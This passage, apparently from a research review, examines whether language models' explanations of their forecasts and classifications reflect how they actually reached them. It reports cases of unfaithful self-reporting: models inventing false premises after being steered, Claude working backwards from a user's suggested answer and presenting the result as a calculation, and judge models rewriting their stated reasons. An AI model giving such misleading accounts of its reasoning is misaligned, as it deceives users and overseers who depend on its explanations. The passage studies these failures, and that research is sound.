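A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, scored a correct response higher than an incorrect one about 76% of the time. The probe that the researchers finally chose, which read the activations late in the trace, did no better. This is consistent with the forecast settling early, but the early probe could only distinguish between questions, because all responses to a question share the same prompt. It may have detected that a question was easy even if the model had not yet settled on an answer.

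The probe's estimates were also better calibrated than the model's own. When the model stated a confidence of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. Probes also beat the stated confidence of two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, on this measure.

The researchers then applied a similar probe to the experiments with removed and planted articles. Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the change in the probe's estimate had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in the stated probability. The estimate and the stated probability moved in the same direction in 83.6% of all cases, and in 78.5% of the 107 cases where the forecast moved but the reasoning did not.

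Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it can do. The stated probability and the probe's output both estimate whether the answer is right, and both derive from the model's activations, so one would expect them to move together. Neither shows which article caused a change or whether the stated reason is false. The probe's 0.565 is also not directly comparable with the 0.215 for reasoning text, because it includes the planted articles, while the 0.215 covers only the removed ones. The probe is still evidence that many of the unexplained shifts in stated probability reflected a real internal change.

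### Harder questions settle later

The Eternis models are small and specialised, and general-purpose models do not always settle on an answer so early. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, as they reasoned about multiple-choice questions. Their probes predicted which option the model would finally choose, not just how likely it was to be right. The researchers also cut traces short and forced the model to answer, and used another model to check whether each partial trace had indicated an answer yet.

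On MMLU-Redux, a broad test that relies heavily on recall, the probes and forced answers usually matched the final choice from the start, well before the choice was evident in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved as the trace went on. The contrast was strong for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS.

Two of DeepSeek-R1's answers illustrate the difference. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of over 90% before the trace began. The trace still included a remark about needing to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe's initial prediction was the answer that would be correct in Python 2. The prediction changed late in the trace, at about the point where the difference between the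 two versions came up.

Forecasting a series could resemble either case. A model might continue a regular seasonal pattern immediately, but need written steps to combine that pattern with a price rise and a shop closure.

Predicting an answer early does not prove that the early state causes it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for a causal link in five small models that answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They averaged the activations just before the reasoning, separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The difference between the averages gave a direction,

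w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The position of a new question along this direction predicted the final answer well on most tasks, but less well on logical deduction, where the models gained most from reasoning. The researchers then added αw to the activations as the model wrote, with α setting the strength and sign of the push. This flipped more than half of the answers in many settings and worked better than an equally strong push in a random direction.

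The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. In some traces the model invented false premises to support it, and in others it gave correct premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. This resembles the shop example, where the answer changed first and the reasons followed. However, Cox and colleagues intervened throughout the trace, so they did not isolate the effect of the model's state before it began. The invented premises may also have helped to produce the flipped answers. They had little success in changing the answers of a model trained to reason at length. Using multiple-choice questions with planted hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) found that probes applied before any reasoning could predict whether a model would rationalise the hinted answer.

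### Numbers before their first digit

Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, provide the closest evidence on numerical series. They gave Llama-2-7B a series as text and recorded its activations at the comma after the last value, before it had written any of the next number. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, so it may not have settled even the size of a number before it starts.

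Their probe predicted the number in two parts, its order of magnitude m and a scaled value s:

forecast = s × 10^m, where m = ⌊log₁₀ |forecast|⌋.

For a forecast of 110, m is 2 and s is 1.1. The probe's target was the mean or median of 100 forecasts sampled from the model, not the true next value. It got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time. On artificial series with values between −1 and 1, its mean squared error was 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series and 0.087 for repeating the last value. It also predicted how widely the model's forecasts would vary. Its 90% intervals contained about 91% of the sampled forecasts on artificial data and 82% on real datasets not used in training.

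Before the model writes the first digit, its activations therefore already contain much of the information needed to predict its forecast. But the activations also contain information about the past values. The probe was a neural network, so it may have calculated a forecast from those values instead of reading one the model had already formed. Training the same network on the raw series would help to distinguish these possibilities. *Forecasting Emerges from Auto-Regressive Pretraining* reports usable forecasts from the activations of a much smaller model with a purely linear readout, which can do less calculation of its own.

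Neither study included a request for a rationale. To connect their results to rationalisation, an experimenter could probe the model at the end of the series, let it write its technical analysis, and compare the probe's prediction with the forecast the model gives afterwards.

### When an early answer makes a rationale false

A model may have computed a forecast soundly even if the forecast was completely settled before the reasoning started. For example, it may have continued the alternating pattern in the shop's sales, and a rationale written afterwards may report this correctly. Forced answering cannot distinguish that case from one where the model picks a round number and then justifies it with crossing averages, because the early answer matches the final one in both. The forum post *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* relays a similar argument, that an answer's dependence on the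 trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for the trace to be faithful.

An early leaning can also act through the trace. Zaman and Srivastava separated these effects in small models that answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Let x be the prompt without the hint and x_h the prompt with it, and let r and r_h be the traces that the model wrote in each case. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

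direct effect = p(x_h, r) − p(x, r),

indirect effect = p(x, r_h) − p(x, r).

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the old trace, and the indirect effect by using the new trace without the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly different from zero for every model and dataset, so the traces helped to produce the answer even though they never mentioned this important influence. Time-R1 made larger errors when its reasoning was corrupted, which indicates that written reasoning can affect numbers too. A forecast that the model was already leaning towards may therefore still depend partly on the argument that follows.

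To show that a rationale is false, researchers need evidence of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing provides a rare example. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the prompt mentioned that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied by 5 to get 4. The researchers traced which internal features influenced the 0.8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer. It had divided 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by, and presented the result as the cosine.

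The researchers tested this by suppressing the features involved, which moved the model away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the model changed its working to reach the new one. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the problem, because the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8 at one decimal place. The researchers chose this example with a clear guess about what they would find, and their method does not capture everything in the network. The example shows that such backward reasoning can happen but does not establish how often it does.

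A model would have the same opportunity if its forecasting prompt included an analyst's estimate. If the analyst suggested 110 for the shop's ninth month, the model could work backwards from the latest figure of 105 to a growth rate of 4.8%, then claim that the rate came from the sales history. If the estimate were 104 instead, it would report a 1% decline from the same eight figures.

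## Do the stated methods match the numbers?

Some rationales describe a method precisely enough for a reader to apply it and compare the result with the model's output. Suppose the rationale for the shop model's forecast of 110 describes adding the average monthly change to the latest figure. Sales rose by 3 over seven months, so this method gives 105 + 3/7, or about 105.4. Either the model did not use the method or it made a mistake in applying it.

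Now suppose the model's stated method is to add 5% to the six-month average of 105.00. That gives 110.25, which rounds to the forecast, but the model could have produced 110 first and then fitted the 5% to it. A better test is to apply the method to other data. If month three is raised to 111, for example, the six-month average is 106.00 and the method would give about 111.3.

Researchers have made comparisons like these mostly with classification tasks. They find that models often describe their own methods badly, but the explanations still help people and programs predict what the models will do.

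### Rules drawn as boundaries

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to classify points on a plane. Each of 20 tasks had its own pattern, such as rings, stripes or a checkerboard. The model received 160 labelled points and 40 unlabelled ones. In a single reply, it had to label the 40, explain its rule in words and write the rule as a short formula. The researchers drew the boundary between the classes from the formula, then judged by eye whether the boundary and the predictions matched the true pattern.

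| Predictions match the data | Stated rule matches the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

Only the four tasks in the middle row clearly show a rule that the model did not follow, because its predictions fitted the pattern and its stated rule did not. In the ten tasks where neither fitted, the rule could still match the predictions. For example, a model might mistake a checkerboard for stripes, label the points accordingly and report that it looked for stripes. That rationale would be faithful to how the model made its predictions, even though it was wrong about the data.

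Garnelo and Czarnecki did not report how often the rule and the predictions agreed with each other, although their formulas would make this easy to calculate:

agreement = (points where the rule gives the model's own label) / 40.

The required format may also have encouraged false rules. In a separate test on the same 20 patterns, the model saw 60 labelled points and labelled a grid of 400 others. On 91.0% of the grid, its answers matched those of a nearest-neighbour program, which gives each new point the label of the closest known one. If the model worked in a similar way when it had to explain itself, each answer would have depended on where all the labelled points lay. No short formula could have described that method, but the explanation in words could have.

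The paper also mentions traces in which the model writes that it will guess, but it neither quotes nor counts them. If the labels were guesses, such a statement would be faithful, and more useful than an invented rule. Guessing made sense on larger tables. When the researchers mixed the columns of real datasets into 16 or more new ones, the model usually did no better than always picking the most common class.

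Even there, the model was not simply picking the most common class. Garnelo and Czarnecki compared its answers on the real datasets with those of 252 conventional classifiers, and the closest match gave the same answer as the model only 64.8% of the time. Replacing a growing share of each classifier's answers with the most common class raised its agreement with the model by at most 0.64 percentage points. Nobody yet knows how the model chose those answers, so it is unclear what method a truthful explanation would have described.

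### Which way a factor pushes

A rationale can make a more modest claim, such as that high debt raises the predicted risk of bankruptcy. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, checked claims of this kind with SHAP, a method that estimates how far each input pushed a prediction up or down by adding the input to various combinations of the others and averaging the effect. The estimates for one case add up to its prediction:

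prediction = average prediction + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M,

where φ_j is the contribution of input j and M is the number of inputs.

The researchers tested four small open-weight models, with three to nine billion parameters, on three financial tables. The models estimated the probability that a company would go bankrupt within a year, that a borrower would repay a loan, or that a finance worker's licence would lapse within a month. The researchers calculated SHAP values for 250 cases per table. They classed an input's effect as positive if its values and its SHAP values had a correlation above 0.1, negative if the correlation was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. Separately, they gave each model the input's name and asked whether its effect would be positive, neutral or negative.

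| Average agreement with SHAP | Label only | Label with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Choosing at random among three labels would give about 33%, so two of the models were close to chance. The percentages are imprecise, though, because the tables had only 47 numerical inputs in total. Both Qwen and Mistral were wrong about the most influential input in the bankruptcy table, answering "positive" when the SHAP values showed a strongly negative effect.

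The question concerned an input's impact on "the classification task" rather than on a particular prediction, and the model might reasonably have answered about companies in general instead of its own behaviour. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the answers came from associations with words such as "cash" and "profit", and they suggest replacing the names with neutral labels to reduce this bias. If they are right, the models named a plausible effect without observing the real one, as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. The correlation can also miss a large effect, because an input that raises the predicted risk at both very high and very low values could still count as neutral.

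### What would have changed the answer

Rationales sometimes include a threshold, such as "I would have forecast a fall if month eight had been below 103". In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested similar statements from seven models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. They used tables small enough that they could ask each model about every possible case. One task, predicting from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000, had 1,920 combinations. The answers showed every point where the model switched from no to yes.

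The researchers then asked each model to alter a case so that its own prediction would change, and looked up the altered case on the map. On the income task, the alterations worked 97% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate fell to 36%, because the models usually changed too little.

The earlier successes came from changes so large that they revealed little. When o3 was asked to alter a house so that its predicted price would be above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. Across all models and tasks, models asked for the smallest change gave the right answer only 14.9% of the time.

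Unstable predictions do not explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its unsuccessful changes failed under every wording. The models seemed able to identify which direction of change would alter their answer but not how large the change had to be, which matters as much as direction in a numerical forecast.

### Factors that the explanation mentions

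The study closest to forecasting is *TimeLitmus* (2026), in which Gong, Jiang and colleagues gave ten models a numerical history and a report of an event. The models predicted how a share price would respond to financial news, or how traffic would respond to an accident, and explained their answers. They chose from four categories for shares, such as "strong downward", and three for traffic. The researchers built pairs of cases that differed only in the history or only in the event and had different correct answers.

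They counted a changed factor as cited if the explanation for either case mentioned it. Their measure of whether the predictions supported the citation was

support = (pairs with the factor cited and both answers correct) / (pairs with the factor cited).

When the traffic history changed, eight of the ten models cited it in more than 90% of pairs, but support ranged from 4.4% to 21.6% across all ten models.

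This measure counts a model as unsupported whether it ignores the changed history or responds to it but picks the wrong category. In the second case, the model did use the factor it cited. The low figures therefore do not mean that the models ignored the history in four out of five pairs. The task was also hard for human annotators, who got both answers right in 46.7% of a sample of these traffic pairs, compared with 30.0% for the best model.

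The results for shares give some evidence that the models' explanations indicate when they are using the price history correctly. When the history changed, all ten models did better on the pairs where they cited the change than on the full set. DeepSeek R1 got both answers right in 30.3% of the pairs where it cited the change and in 13.7% of all pairs. However, a more obvious change might have made both the citation and the right answers more likely.

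In one pair, MiniMax-M3 was given the same 30 days of falling share prices twice, once with an analyst's downgrade and once with an upgrade. It predicted a strong fall both times, but it treated the news as negative in its first explanation and positive in its second. This is close to the missing experiment, in which a forecast stays the same while its technical reasons change, but the reasons here were about news, and this is a single example. The second explanation could be faithful if it also said that the falling price outweighed the upgrade.

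### Predicting a forecast from its explanation

Another approach is to measure simulatability, or how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. *XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply it to explanations of time-series forecasts. The forecasts came from five conventional programs, including ARIMA, a standard statistical method, and DeepAR, a neural network. A language model received the history and the forecast and wrote an explanation. GPT-4, as the reader, then tried to reproduce the forecast from the history and the explanation.

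If H is the history, F(H) the program's forecast, e the explanation and S(H, e) the reader's attempt, then

direct simulatability = distance between F(H) and S(H, e).

Smaller distances are better. A weakness of this measure is that the explanation can give the answer away. "The forecast is 110" would earn a perfect score and explain nothing. Aksu and colleagues therefore added a second version. GPT-4 wrote code to generate a new series H′ that fitted the explanation, the program forecast this series, and the reader tried to reproduce the new forecast with the old explanation:

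synthetic simulatability = distance between F(H′) and S(H′, e).

They tested both versions on yearly series from three collections. As a control, they used explanations the language model wrote for a random forecast. The distance is a percentage error that ranges from 0 to 2. The figures below are averages over the 15 combinations of program and collection.

| What the reader received | Direct | Synthetic |
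|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Explanation of a random forecast | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Explanation of the actual forecast | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Explanations of the actual forecast gave the best result in every combination, but explanations of a random forecast provided about two thirds of the improvement on the original series and more than half on the new ones. Aksu and colleagues attribute this to how they produced the explanations, which began with a summary of the trend, the seasonal pattern and other statistics. A good description of the history helps a reader to forecast even when the forecast it accompanies is random.

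In a small study, people drew their own forecasts for 20 series before and after reading an explanation. Their accuracy improved by 5% with explanations that both measures had classed as useful and fell by 11% with the others.

A language model wrote these explanations after the forecast, seeing only the history and the forecast numbers. It had to guess how ARIMA or DeepAR had produced those numbers, yet many of its explanations passed the test. An explanation can therefore have high simulatability without describing the forecaster's actual method.

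### The case for self-explanations

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides the strongest evidence that models' explanations of their own answers contain real information. It tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. The tasks were yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and choices in moral dilemmas. Each model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two cases came from real data and differed in at most two features.

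The study measures the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.50% to 82.05%, which is 34.7% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Among the Qwen 3 models, the short explanations shown to users produced larger gains than the full reasoning traces. Young had found that visible answers often left out hints that the traces mentioned, so a text can omit an influence and still be more useful for predicting what a model does in ordinary cases.

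The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes predictions but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where the explanations of some small models made the predictions worse. All five predictors were wrong after reading roughly 7% of the explanations from leading models and 15% of those from the smallest. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, but in some cases the predictors might have been wrong anyway.

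GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, on the principle of taking no active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though the same principle would have ruled that out.

### How much comes from self-knowledge?

To test whether a model's own explanation has any special value, the researchers replaced it with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The average gain for each family ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% with the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes, so the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the benefit. Similarly, in the job-application study that Nisbett and Wilson described, outsiders who guessed did as well as the readers who reported on their own judgments.

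The remaining advantage was small, at 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but it appeared in all five model families. One of them, Gemma 3, does not write separate reasoning traces, so access to a trace cannot fully explain the advantage. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. However, they varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so some explanations may have helped to produce the answers.

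The gain also depends on how the reader predicts unaided. Without explanations, the five predictors too often expected the answer to change between similar cases. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut the figure to 18.2%. The predictors that were best without explanations improved by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A skilled reader may therefore learn less from a rationale than these averages suggest.

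Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both human participants and language models. Their readers had the opposite habit of repeating the model's original answer, which explanations also partly corrected. The benefit varied with the reader and with how the researchers constructed the new questions.

### Useful on average, wrong in a given case

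The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible. Suppose readers make 100 predictions and get 72 right without explanations and 82 right with them, roughly the figures for GPT-5.2. The explanations might have corrected 15 wrong predictions and made 5 right ones wrong. They would be worth reading, but someone with a single explanation could not tell whether it was one that helped or one that misled.

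The studies also required different amounts of detail. Just knowing that age matters often helps predict whether a model will classify a second patient as high-risk. Mayne and colleagues asked models for the exact point at which the answer changes, and Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for a complete rule. Mayne was a lead author of both the decision-boundary study and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Together, the two studies suggest that models can often identify a relevant factor without being able to specify precisely how they use it.

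In the shop example, a rationale that cites rising sales might help a reader predict that the model's forecasts will usually exceed the latest figure, but it would not help much in deciding between 107 and 110. The rationale might also be wrong even if the reader's predictions often succeed. If the model just picks a round number above the recent high, its forecasts will still tend to be higher for series that have been rising.

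### A Bitcoin forecast with technical reasons

In *Towards Explainable and Reliable AI in Finance*, Isufaj, Mollá and Prendinger (2025) include a GPT-5 response that shows what a reader can and cannot verify. They gave the model a chart of daily Bitcoin prices from 9 April to 8 July 2025 and asked for a seven-day forecast. They told it to use only the chart and to discuss the technical signals that supported its prediction. GPT-5 forecast a range of $108,500–114,500 and a most likely close of $112,000–113,000.

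Several of its reasons are claims about the chart that anyone with the price records can check:

- Each low since a dip in the middle of the period was higher than the one before.
- Daily price movements had become small around $110,000.
- Buyers had stepped in at $100,000–101,000, and later lows lay at $106,000–108,000.
- The price had stalled at $112,000–113,000 without a "bearish engulfing", a falling day whose range from open to close covers that of the rising day before it.

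The model's explanation includes the claim that small movements favoured a continued rise, which a researcher could test on many past charts but not on this one. Its description of the resistance to higher prices as "shallow, not dominant" is too vague to test.

The response gives the current price as $112,100, but Isufaj and colleagues put it at about $108,000. If their figure is right, the model misread the chart, and the forecast it described as almost no change was a rise of about 4%.

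Bitcoin closed near $117,000 on the seventh day. Isufaj and colleagues credit the model with the right direction and an error of only 1.3%. That error matches the distance from $117,000 to $115,500, the top of a scenario the model gave a 25% probability. Its most likely forecast was about 4% too low, and the actual price was above its expected range.

None of these checks shows where the forecast came from. The most likely close was almost the same as the price the model took to be current, so the model may have repeated the last value by default. The prompt asked for technical signals, so the response would probably have included some however the model made the forecast. A researcher could test whether the rising lows affected the forecast by redrawing the chart without them and keeping the final price the same.

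## How readers and automated judges respond to the explanations

Readers often fail to tell an informative rationale from one that only sounds informative, and some automated judges give higher scores to rationales for sounding informative. Most of the evidence on numerical forecasts comes from language models used in place of human readers. Experiments with people have had more mixed results.

### High ratings without the evidence

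An informative rationale depends on its writer knowing what produced the forecast. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge affects how highly judges rate an explanation. They trained four conventional programs to forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, then had three language models explain the forecasts to a lay reader. Some prompts included attribution data from SHAP or a similar method, LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to the forecast. Others gave only the forecast, the inputs and the program's usual error. The only judges were two language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, which rated the 660 explanations from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to lay readers, relevance to experts and helpfulness.

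Explanations written with attribution data received an average rating of 4.28, compared with 4.24 for those written without it. The data clearly affected only the ratings of relevance for experts, accounting for about 2% of their variation (omega-squared 0.02). The choice of language model accounted for 50% of the variation on that criterion and 20–38% on the others. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66 and those of the much smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 3.90, although DeepSeek-R1 was partly rating its own work.

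High ratings for explanations written without attribution data are a cause for concern, because the writer does not know which inputs mattered. The writer can see last week's consumption and knows that people use more electricity in winter, which is enough for a sensible account of why a program might have forecast 175 kilowatt-hours. Some of these accounts will be right, since the obvious factors are often the real ones. But if ratings are nearly the same with and without the data, they cannot show whether the writer knew the cause. Even on the accuracy criterion, which was supposed to measure faithfulness to the attribution values, explanations written without those values scored 4.49, compared with 4.53 for SHAP and 4.57 for LIME.

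### Five tests of usefulness

The same group (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) then tested in *Quality Without Usefulness* whether highly rated explanations help a reader to do anything. They used forecasts for 60 weeks from XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each explained the forecasts from the SHAP values. The same two models also acted as the readers, with prompts that described them as having a limited background in statistics, and they made all 2,730 judgments.

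In each comparison, the reader had the same figures with and without the explanation, so the tests measured what the prose added.

| Reader's task | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 |
| The same, in a test that included a control text | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.26 |
| Predict how changing three inputs would alter the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 |
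| Estimate the error after studying five earlier forecasts | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.32 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of a correct answer with and without the explanation, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Only the result for corrupted inputs is too large to be easily explained by chance. The explanations may still have helped on the other tasks. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the task with five earlier forecasts runs from 0.75 to 4.61, which includes both a small loss and a large gain.

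Estimating the error was also a poor test of an explanation. The reader chose among four ranges. Always choosing 5–15% would have been right for 29 of the 60 weeks (48%), more often than the models were with or without explanations. An explanation of the forecast does not show how much electricity the household actually used, so even a perfect one might not have helped.

The control text was an explanation of a different week's forecast, so it had the right form but described the wrong figures. Readers given the control text were correct 45.8% of the time. Readers' confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real explanation and 3.90 with the control text. The increase was statistically clear for the real explanation (p = 0.002) and borderline for the control text (p = 0.051). The difference between the two could be chance (p = 0.12).

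Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content, but the two models responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose by 0.28 with the real explanation and by 0.09 with the wrong one, so the content may have affected its confidence. GPT-4o's confidence did not change with the real explanation and rose by 0.09 with the wrong one. The effects were also small. In the first error-estimation test, SHAP values and the program's usual error alone raised average confidence from 3.33 to 3.81, and the explanation added another 0.11, which could be chance.

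In the test with corrupted inputs, the researchers replaced the household's recent consumption with implausibly low values in cold months and implausibly high ones in warm months, then reran XGBoost and SHAP. The language models explained the new forecasts as if nothing were wrong, and readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable. The explanations described the SHAP values faithfully, so an explanation can be faithful to a forecast and still give false reassurance.

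The explanations seem to have made readers more willing to call any forecast reliable, without making them worse at telling good forecasts from bad. Without explanations, readers called 95.0% of the normal forecasts and 70.0% of the corrupted ones reliable. With explanations, those figures rose to 98.3% and 85.0%. In the paper's statistical model, explanations roughly tripled the odds of a "reliable" rating for both kinds of forecast, though the increase for normal forecasts could be chance (p = 0.08). The practical harm is still serious, because readers with explanations caught only half as many corrupted forecasts as readers without them.

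### Do people respond in the same way?

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that explanations would mislead people even more than they mislead language models, because people are more easily swayed by fluent writing. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gives some reason for doubt. The study collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people and 13,600 from language models for answers to common-sense questions. Rationales for or against an answer shifted both sets of ratings, but the models were more sensitive to them. Experiments with model readers may therefore overstate the effect on people.

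*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested how people responded to AI predictions shown either alone or with explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations appeared to increase reliance on the predictions, but they did not meaningfully improve people's accuracy or how well their confidence matched their accuracy. People who saw only the predictions followed correct ones more often than incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones, which resembles the result for corrupted inputs.

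One defence of explanations is that they help readers spot errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports evidence for this from an experiment in which people answered questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test, with help from an AI.

| Help from the AI | Agreed with its correct answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
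| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people given explanations did better than the AI alone. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

The result may not carry over to forecasts. An LSAT question usually contains what a reader needs to check an argument, so a reader who finds a faulty step has good reason to reject the answer. In the shop example, a reader can check whether the averages crossed, but not whether a crossing should lead to sales of 110.

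A rationale might also help readers form hypotheses. An analyst who reads about the crossing averages could calculate them, find that the gap has narrowed, and look for other evidence of growth. This can be useful even if the crossing did not influence the forecast, as long as the analyst treats it as an idea to check rather than an account of how the model reached 110. None of these experiments measured that benefit.

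### Scoring technical vocabulary

Researchers also use language models to judge the reasoning behind forecasts, and the criteria can reward technical language that had no effect on the forecast. *SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system that searches for relevant news and learns rules from its past errors. The researchers had Grok-4.20-Reasoning compare the system's rationales with those of simpler versions on four criteria. One was "Correct use of domain-specific terminology", and its examples included "support levels" and "seasonality". The shop model's rationale about crossing averages would do well on this criterion whether or not the averages influenced its forecast. Training a model on such scores would add to the pressures that favour plausible explanations over faithful ones.

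The judge also received a list of events that occurred during the forecast period, but not the actual values of the series. It had to assess whether each rationale plausibly linked these events to the predicted changes. If the list includes a shortage, the judge may favour a rationale that emphasises shortages, even if they had no effect on the forecast. It is unclear how much hindsight this list provided, because the paper also describes the events as those retrieved by a simpler version of the system, whose search was supposed to stop at the forecast date.

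Another criterion was whether the numbers matched the narrative. This would catch a rationale that predicts a sharp drop alongside rising numbers, but a rationale written to fit a number the model has already chosen would pass easily.

The judge preferred the full system's rationales to those of a version with basic news search in 55.6% of comparisons, and preferred the other version's in 16.9%. The rationales it preferred did not always come with more accurate forecasts. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the underlying model, the judge preferred the full system to a version without the learned rules by 41.0% to 26.2%, even though the full system was less accurate on five of the seven tasks. It was much more accurate on the other two. The judge may have preferred the full system's rationales partly because the rules gave the model more technical material to cite.

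However, technical language sometimes describes a calculation the model used. In one example, SEER took a memory module's June price of $875.18, applied a learned multiplier of 1.78, and forecast $1,557.82 for July. The forecast matches the product of the two numbers to the cent, which would be hard to explain if the model had not used the multiplier.

Tan and colleagues adapted their criteria from *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that provides some evidence for automated judging. The judge's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.70, and models with higher reasoning scores also forecast more accurately. But one of the four scores was for forecasting correctness, which may explain part of the link with accuracy. The scores could also diverge, as on hourly taxi data, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest of three models for domain relevance (4.53 out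 of 5) and lowest for consistency between its reasoning and its numbers (2.77).

Reasoning also made some of the benchmark's forecasts worse, which Ahamed and colleagues call "narrative bias". For Amazon's share price, asking for reasoning before the forecast raised the error from 0.715 to 1.114, on a scale where 1 is roughly the error of repeating the last cycle. In such cases the invented story probably influenced the forecast, so it was a bad reason but not necessarily a rationalisation.

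### Judges that rationalise their own verdicts

Judge models usually give reasons for their verdicts, and these can be rationalisations too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open-weight models that compared summaries of documents, not forecasts. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed a summary to a language model or an older program, or gave it an uninformative badge. They measured how far the labels pulled the verdicts by

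share = shift towards the verdict the label favours / total shift in verdicts.

With labels in their original positions, the share was 1.00 for all five judges. With the badge, it was about 1.00 for three of them. When the researchers swapped the labels, it fell to almost zero. A judge that only favoured one label should have kept favouring it after the swap, so something else may also have affected the verdicts. A high share can also accompany a small shift. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, shares of 0.35–0.70 corresponded to shifts of only 4–11 percentage points.

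The judges also rewrote their explanations when labels appeared, even if their verdicts stayed the same. This resembles the missing forecasting experiment, with a verdict in place of a forecast. The explanations differed by an average of 0.75–0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems implausibly high. The paper defines the difference as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, so 0.75 would require a similarity of −0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict should be much more alike than that. The paper also doesn't compare this difference with the effect of a harmless change to the prompt, which might have altered the wording too.

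The judges' instability was clearer when the researchers showed them swapped labels and then revealed the correct ones. The judges changed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases. This rate fell to 5–22% when the judges had to record evidence from the texts before scoring the summaries.

When the judges were given criteria to consider (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency), the share of movement towards padded summaries rose from 0.35–0.70 to 0.90–0.97, and the share towards summaries rewritten in a more confident tone rose from 0.35–0.65 to 0.90–0.96. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and did not test larger models. If larger judges share this weakness, a long, confident list of technical indicators could win a comparison even under criteria meant to reward careful analysis.

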